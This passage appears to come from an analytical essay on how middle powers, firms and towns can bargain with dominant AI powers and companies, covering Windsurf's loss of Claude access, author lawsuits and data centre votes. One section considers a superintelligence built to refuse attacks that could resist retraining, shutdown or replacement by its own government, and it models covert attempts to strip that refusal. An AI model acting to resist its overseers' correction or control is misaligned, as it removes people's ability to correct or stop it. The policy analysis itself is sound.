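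Money is the main difficulty. Brookings estimates that the effort would need several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European and national funds could supply only tens of billions. It proposes using government purchasing to help fill the gap. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year, so committing even 1 per cent would create €20 billion of demand, twice the public money available for the EU's computing centres. Washington might respond by restricting access to chips or using its security ties to discourage participation.

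Brookings also recommends keeping open-weight models as a fallback. In June, an organization with such a model on its own servers could have switched to it when Fable 5 disappeared. It would have lost some quality, because open models lag the best proprietary ones by five to twelve months, according to figures Tran cites. If new open releases stopped and the leading companies kept advancing, the lag would be 17 to 24 months a year later. A fallback therefore gives a country time to find another supplier, but only if the country has enough chips to run the model. Even Japan's flagship project for industrial AI, Noetra, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

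### If one power pulls far ahead

These strategies work best while the dominant power needs something from the other states or fears that they will turn to its rival. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay also published by the research institute Forethought, considers what happens if neither condition holds. It predicts that American companies will develop superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and describes a scenario in which the United States produces 99 per cent of the world's output.

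The essay argues that this would greatly increase American military power, which would raise p, the chance that an attack succeeds. The effects on the other terms are inferences. Autonomous weapons could lower C, the cost of conquest, by replacing soldiers. Cheap surveillance could lower C further by making an occupied population easier to control, which would weaken the threat of long resistance that total defence relies on. A country whose machines could do most kinds of work would also need less foreign labour and fewer imports, so B would fall.

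V, the value of conquest, might fall too, because nobody would need to seize a country to keep a rival out. Suppose that before the leader pulls ahead, p = 0.9, V = 60, C = 40 and B = 25. War is worth 0.9 × 60 − 40 = 14, less than the 25 from peace. If p then rises to 0.99 while V falls to 40, C to 5 and B to 5, war is worth 0.99 × 40 − 5 = 34.6, more than the 5 from peace, even though conquest is less valuable than before. With the new values of p, C and B, the small state is safe only if V is below about 10.

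A dominant AI power might be able to coerce other countries without invading them. If their hospitals, banks and armies relied on its AI, a threat to withdraw it could be enough.

A small state can ally itself in advance with the power likely to win the race to superintelligence, a strategy that *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls the "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if the patron develops superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a devastating war with its rival, and still treats its ally well once it no longer needs one. If the patron has a 60 per cent chance of winning the race, a 70 per cent chance of avoiding both loss of control and war, and a 70 per cent chance of treating its ally well, the wager succeeds about 29 per cent of the time.

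### Trading support for access while rivalry lasts

The Forethought essay proposes a two-stage plan for middle powers. In the first stage, they help the United States compete with China and demand lasting access to advanced AI in return. They would host data centres, use American AI widely, buy shares in the companies that make it and support American foreign policy. They would also maintain relations with China, so that they could credibly threaten to sell it chips and chipmaking equipment if Washington cut them off.

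The hope is that access would keep these countries economically important. AI needs factories, skilled workers and established suppliers to create value, and most of these are outside the United States. If AI companies also compete on price, much of the gain should go to their customers. This would keep B high, at least until robots can replace the foreign factories and workers.

Some of the bargaining tools look weak after the June 2026 order. It applied to people by nationality, so a data centre on British soil would not by itself have preserved British access, and shareholders could not have overruled it. One reader of the essay doubted that most middle powers could build data centres on the necessary scale.

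The threat to turn to China is stronger, but dangerous for countries that rely on American troops. It would also be less credible if Beijing restricted access to its best models. Brookings opposes such threats. It notes that American companies need European and Asian chip machinery, materials and memory, but says that using them as leverage would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid.

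The essay's most drastic idea is to give allies the means to destroy American data centres if Washington broke the deal. This resembles the Swiss threat to blow up their own Alpine tunnels, except that the targets would belong to the stronger power. The United States would have to agree to the arrangement, and could try to disable the mechanism once its lead was large enough.

### An AI that refuses to attack

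In the second stage, middle powers would use their remaining leverage to have the leading power's superintelligence built to refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. This is meant to solve the commitment problem. A future president can break a promise, but an AI that the armed forces depended on might prevent him from acting.

The optimistic argument is that the United States would give up little, because seizing other countries is not one of its important goals. In return, those countries would cooperate with it and no longer have reasons to threaten its data centres. American pressure over Greenland in 2026 counts against the claim about US goals.

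The main objection, which the paper also gives, is that the commitment would bind only if the United States could not retrain the AI, switch it off, build a stronger one or destroy its data centres. That would mean permanently handing military and political power to a machine. Other countries could not verify the commitment by inspecting how the AI was trained. They would have to judge whether the AI could withstand the people and other AI systems trying to overcome it, which the paper compares to predicting "who would win this civil war".

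A dispute earlier in 2026 illustrates how a government might get around an AI's refusal. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and its competitor OpenAI stepped in within hours, according to Gupta. A commitment built into one company's AI would be of little use if the government could buy another company's.

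Secrecy makes the problem worse. Suppose, as above, that an attack with AI is worth 34.6 to the leader and peace is worth 5. If an attempt to remove the AI's refusal has a chance x of success, and discovery after a failed attempt would cost the leader 20, the attempt pays when

34.6x − 20(1 − x) > 5,

or when x is above about 46 per cent. But if it can try in secret and keep the benefits of peace after failing, even a tiny chance makes the attempt worthwhile. The guarantee would therefore need constant outside inspection as well as a well-designed AI.

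An AI that reliably refused to help interfere with a small state would still offer less protection than Belgium's guarantee did, because it would not defend the state from an attack by other means. Belgium's guarantee helped restore the country in 1918 because its guarantors won the war. The AI's makers would also have to decide whether cutting off a country's access to AI counted as interference.

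One proposal is a weaker commitment lasting two years. This would cover a period in which AI might improve itself very quickly through better software alone, after which the leader might need foreign chips again. A temporary limit is easier to accept than a permanent transfer of power. But if the leader no longer needed its foreign suppliers when the commitment expired, they would have nothing left to bargain with.

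For now, the essay recommends that middle powers press Washington to disclose the rules for AI in its government and to design military AI to obey international law. These requests are modest, and middle powers can make them while the United States still wants their help.

### Seeking a slowdown

Before asking for an AI that refuses to attack them, middle powers could ask the leading AI power to pause or slow development. Two objections are that the United States might refuse if it thought the danger of losing control of AI was low, and that a pause would only postpone the problem. A delay would still help countries whose leverage was shrinking, because they could negotiate before they lost it.

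*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* doubts that middle powers can force a halt on their own. Several of them together control important parts of the chip supply, so a joint demand would be stronger, but each would risk American retaliation. Pressing for a better share of AI's benefits could also undermine a slowdown. The author concedes that alerting more governments to superintelligence might speed up the race. One reader objected that no country's share was worth a greater risk of losing control of AI.

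### Whether one power could dominate so quickly

Liu doubts that any superpower can take over the whole AI supply chain, because different countries control different parts of it, from minerals and energy to specialized machinery and skilled workers. Even China, the largest producer of raw silicon, relies on Germany and South Korea for about 69 per cent of its purification. She recommends small coalitions of countries that each supply something the others need.

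Her description fits the present supply chain well, but her example of South Korea replacing Japanese chemicals shows that a determined customer can escape a supplier's control. A country with much better AI might do so faster, but it would still have to build factories and train or replace their workers, which could give its rivals time to catch up.

The disagreement is therefore largely about speed. Middle powers can keep bargaining and build alternatives if the leader takes ten years to replace its foreign suppliers, but if it takes two, they need firm terms before the process is far along. They can watch for signs of this process, such as domestic substitutes for ASML's machines or Korean memory chips, a falling share of AI companies' revenue from abroad, and a growing delay between a model's release to American users and its release to everyone else.

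## Firms and communities that depend on a dominant AI company

Unlike small states, firms and towns that deal with a large AI company can turn to a court with the power to order the stronger side to pay or to stop. A judge will enforce their contracts, and competition law limits how a dominant company may treat its customers and rivals. But no general rule obliges an AI company to keep selling to a customer, or a data centre developer to choose a particular town.

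### How Windsurf lost its supplier

Windsurf makes a coding tool that lets programmers choose among AI models from several developers. In June 2025 it announced that Anthropic was cutting off nearly all its direct access to the Claude 3 models with less than a week's warning. In a notice now published as Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), Windsurf said it had been willing to pay for the capacity.

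Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of reports that its competitor OpenAI was buying Windsurf. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes him as saying "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned a shortage of computing power. An earlier warning came when Anthropic released Claude 4 and did not give Windsurf direct access on launch day, while rival tools such as Cursor got it, according to The American Bazaar.

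Windsurf bought what capacity it could from other companies that host Claude, but could not find enough in time. It removed direct access to Claude for free users, who could still use the model by paying Anthropic themselves. It also cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to attract users. In July OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf fell through, and Cognition, another coding company, bought it instead. Paying users had direct access to Claude again by 16 July, about six weeks after the cut-off.

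Windsurf's hedging among rival suppliers failed when one of them came to believe that Windsurf was about to join another. A small state can lose a great power's trust in the same way, but it cannot solve the problem by changing owners. Competition law would probably not have helped Windsurf much, because American courts rarely force a company to supply a rival.

### Preparing for a cut-off

If a firm's second supplier hosts the same model, the firm's prompts will work as before, but the model's developer may still control the supply. A different developer's model gives better protection, though the firm has to retest its prompts and may get worse results. Windsurf could promote Gemini at once because its tool already offered it.

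A firm can switch AI suppliers more easily if it keeps its own copies of its data, prompts and test cases in a form that any supplier can use. Running the test cases on a replacement shows where it does worse before customers find out. An open-weight model on the firm's own servers is the hardest to take away and can keep essential work going, as it can for a country.

A contract can require several months' notice and specify what happens if a competitor buys the customer. It offers less protection against a government order like the one that made Anthropic suspend two models in June 2026.

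Windsurf described what it did to cope but gave no figure for lost sales. Suppose a firm needs 30 days to switch models and loses $20,000 each day it has no model. With six days' notice of a cut-off, it goes 24 days without a model and loses $480,000. If it has already tested a replacement and can switch in ten days, it goes four days without one and loses $80,000. The preparation saves $400,000 if a cut-off happens, but if the chance of that is 5 per cent a year, it is worth an average of $20,000 a year. A small firm should therefore start with cheap measures, such as portable prompts and a notice clause.

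### Licensing, suing and acting together

Writers and publishers are in a different position, because AI companies have needed their work to train models. Some have sold licences, and others have sued, either alone or as a group.

The New York Times has tried the first two. In December 2023 it sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles without permission, and the case cost it $10.8 million in 2024 alone. In April 2025 a judge let its main copyright claims go ahead. The next month the Times licensed its articles to Amazon for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year.

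Few individual authors could do either. A newspaper has a large archive and new articles every day, while one novel adds little to a collection of millions of books. One author also poses little threat in court, because American law generally allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work. An author of four books could win at most $600,000 and might spend more than that on lawyers.

In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic. Judge William Alsup ruled in 2025 that training AI on copyrighted books was lawful, but that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of books from pirate websites. He then allowed a class action, in which the three authors could represent everyone in the same position. Legal damages for the 482,000 books in the eventual settlement could have ranged from about $360 million to more than $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or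 about $3,000 a book.

A court gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books on 20 July 2026. By then authors or publishers had claimed about 91 per cent of the books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The settlement's official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, announced that the first payments would go out in the week of 23 November and cover about 70 per cent of each award. The rest would follow after Anthropic's final payment into the fund.

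Acting together has caused disputes within the group. The Textbook and Academic Authors Association told the court in October that the process for settling competing claims was confusing and favoured publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge* (2026). The court set aside about $101.5 million for the authors' lawyers, just under 7 per cent of the fund. Two law firms left out of the award have appealed (Law360, *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*).

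| Course | Example | Money | Closest strategy of small states | Where the likeness ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License alone | New York Times and Amazon | $20–25 million a year, reportedly | Accommodation: concede some uses and keep the other rights | A court can enforce the limits |
| Sue alone | New York Times against OpenAI and Microsoft | Cost $10.8 million in 2024 | Balancing without allies | The weaker side can win without matching the other's strength |
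| Sue together | Authors against Anthropic | $1.5 billion | Bargaining as a group, as ASEAN tries to do | The result binds every member who did not opt out |

The settlement is a weaker precedent than its size suggests, because the authors' leverage came from the piracy. Under Alsup's ruling, a company that buys its books lawfully may train on them without paying for a licence. Other judges can disagree, but until they do, an author whose book a company has bought has much less to bargain with than the members of this class had.

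### The votes of 3 November 2026

Towns have land with access to power and water, which AI companies cannot copy. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres and sided against the industry in 40, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. Ohio held 21 of these votes. The others were in California, Florida, Illinois, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota and Wisconsin.

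| Place | What voters did |
|---|---|
| Piqua, Ohio | Recalled the mayor and two commissioners who had backed a $1 billion Meta data centre |
| Granville, Pataskala, Sunbury, Trenton and Urbana, Ohio | Passed bans or other limits, with roughly 70 per cent of the vote or more |
| Edgewater, Florida | Wrote a ban into the city charter |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Rejected an extra review of industrial projects, the industry's only win |

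Counts differ slightly, but the overall result is the same. A polling firm cited in Herrera's *After the midterms, Big Tech’s AI data center problem* (2026) found that the industry lost 37 of the 38 contests with complete results. Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) counts thirteen states rather than ten.

Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that citizens rather than officials started more than half the measures on data centres. An organizer in northern Florida told him that people at almost every door brought up their utility bills and data centres.

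A town that bans data centres resembles Finland in 1939, when it refused to lease Hanko to the Soviet Union, because the town will not give a stronger party a site whatever it offers. The Soviet Union invaded after Finland refused, which a developer cannot do. The town risks losing jobs and tax revenue, and its neighbours may get the data centre instead, along with some of the noise and the demand for water.

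Voters' power also depends on state law. Residents of Frederick County, Maryland, wanted a referendum to cancel a 2,614-acre zone for data centres. The state's highest court blocked it, holding that zoning ordinances were not subject to referendums and that the question was unclear in any case. In Piqua, the recall removed the project's supporters from office but did not by itself cancel the project.

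### The agreement in Lancaster

In late 2025 Lancaster, a city in Pennsylvania, made a 20-year community benefits agreement with Chirisa Technology Parks, the developer of two data centre sites. The terms below come from the City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement*. Most of the gaps in the agreement described here come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* (2026), which compares ten such agreements.

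| Matter | What the developer promised | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | All of it clean, or large payments to a city fund | No figure for how much the sites will use |
| Water | At most 20,000 gallons a day per site; the previous user took at least 100,000 | Source of the water not stated |
| Noise | No louder than existing levels at nearby homes and parks | No decibel limit; the city can complain only once every two years |
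| Money | $20 million for economic development and clean energy | Paid in stages, as each building gets its financing and opens |
| Sale of the site | A new owner takes on every obligation | – |

If the developer misses a payment, the city can draw the money from a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay. If the developer breaks any other commitment and does not fix the problem within 30 to 60 days, the city can ask for a court order, which may even halt operations. The city gave no tax breaks.

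Lancaster's policy is accommodation with written limits. The water cap comes closer than the noise clause to Kekkonen's standard of leaving nothing to interpretation. Unlike Finland in its dealings with the Soviet Union, Lancaster has a judge to appeal to and a bank holding the other party's money as security, though nobody yet knows how well these will work. Several people interviewed for the federation's study had never heard of a data centre closing, so the shutdown terms in most agreements remain untested.

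The AI Now Institute's *Considerations for Community Benefits Agreements* argues that these agreements are much weaker than legislation because each covers a single project. Local officials said a town needs both. It needs legislation to close gaps in its zoning rules and an agreement to secure a developer's promises about a particular site.

### What gives a town leverage

A town's main power is over permits. Many towns now require a data centre to get special permission after a public hearing, where approval used to be automatic. Of the 42 local actions that the Federation of American Scientists reviewed, 23 were zoning ordinances and 14 were temporary bans, which gave officials time to write rules.

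Communities can also bargain over water. Frederick County agreed to build a system, at the developer's expense, that would supply up to 5.3 million gallons of treated wastewater a day for cooling. In return, the developer's maximum allocation of drinking water would fall from 1.5 million gallons a day to 0.3 million. The developer would also contribute more than $110 million to schools, parks and other local projects, and the county would freeze its zoning rules during construction.

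Towns have the most leverage over data center developers before they sign anything, but most towns do not use it, according to speakers at a conference of city leaders quoted by Lawrence (2026) in *Cities have leverage over data center developers, experts say*. Once construction has begun, leaving would be expensive for the developer, but the town has already granted the permits it could have bargained with.

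Anti-bribery laws make it hard for a town to openly accept benefits in exchange for approving a project, and informal gifts are not always enforceable, as a legal expert told Spotlight PA (2026). Officials have a stronger legal position when they tie a payment to a harm the project may cause, such as extra work for the fire service.

How much a town can ask of a developer depends on the developer's other options. If the town's site is worth 100 to the developer and the next-best site is worth 90, the town can ask for at most 10 before the developer leaves. Other places are usually willing to compete, since 36 states have subsidy programmes for data centres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development*. Oracle's co-chief executive told investors in September that the company did not have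 all its eggs in one basket.

Cedar Rapids, Iowa, shows what such competition can cost. Under one agreement, the developer pays $18 million into a community fund, and the city returns 70 per cent of its property tax for 20 years. The federation puts the rebate at about $529 million out of as much as $1 billion in tax, which would leave the city with about $489 million, including the fund. Without the rebate and the fund, the city would have collected the full $1 billion if the developer still came. On these figures, the rebate was worth giving only if the city had more than about a 51 per cent chance of losing the project without it. One local official told the federation that incentives are necessary, but Lancaster gave no city tax breaks, and St. Louis has an agreement that rules out subsidies of any kind.

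A town can judge that chance better if it knows what other towns obtained. Developers often insist on confidentiality, and the federation had to use public records requests to get nine of its ten agreements. Towns that bargain alone and in secret are in much the same position as the Baltic governments in 1939, though they have far less to lose.

The November elections may have reduced the developers' options. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that about 45 per cent of planned American capacity is in states likely to restrict data centres. If such restrictions cut the value of the developer's next-best site in the example from 90 to 70, a town that still wants a data centre can ask for 30 instead of 10.
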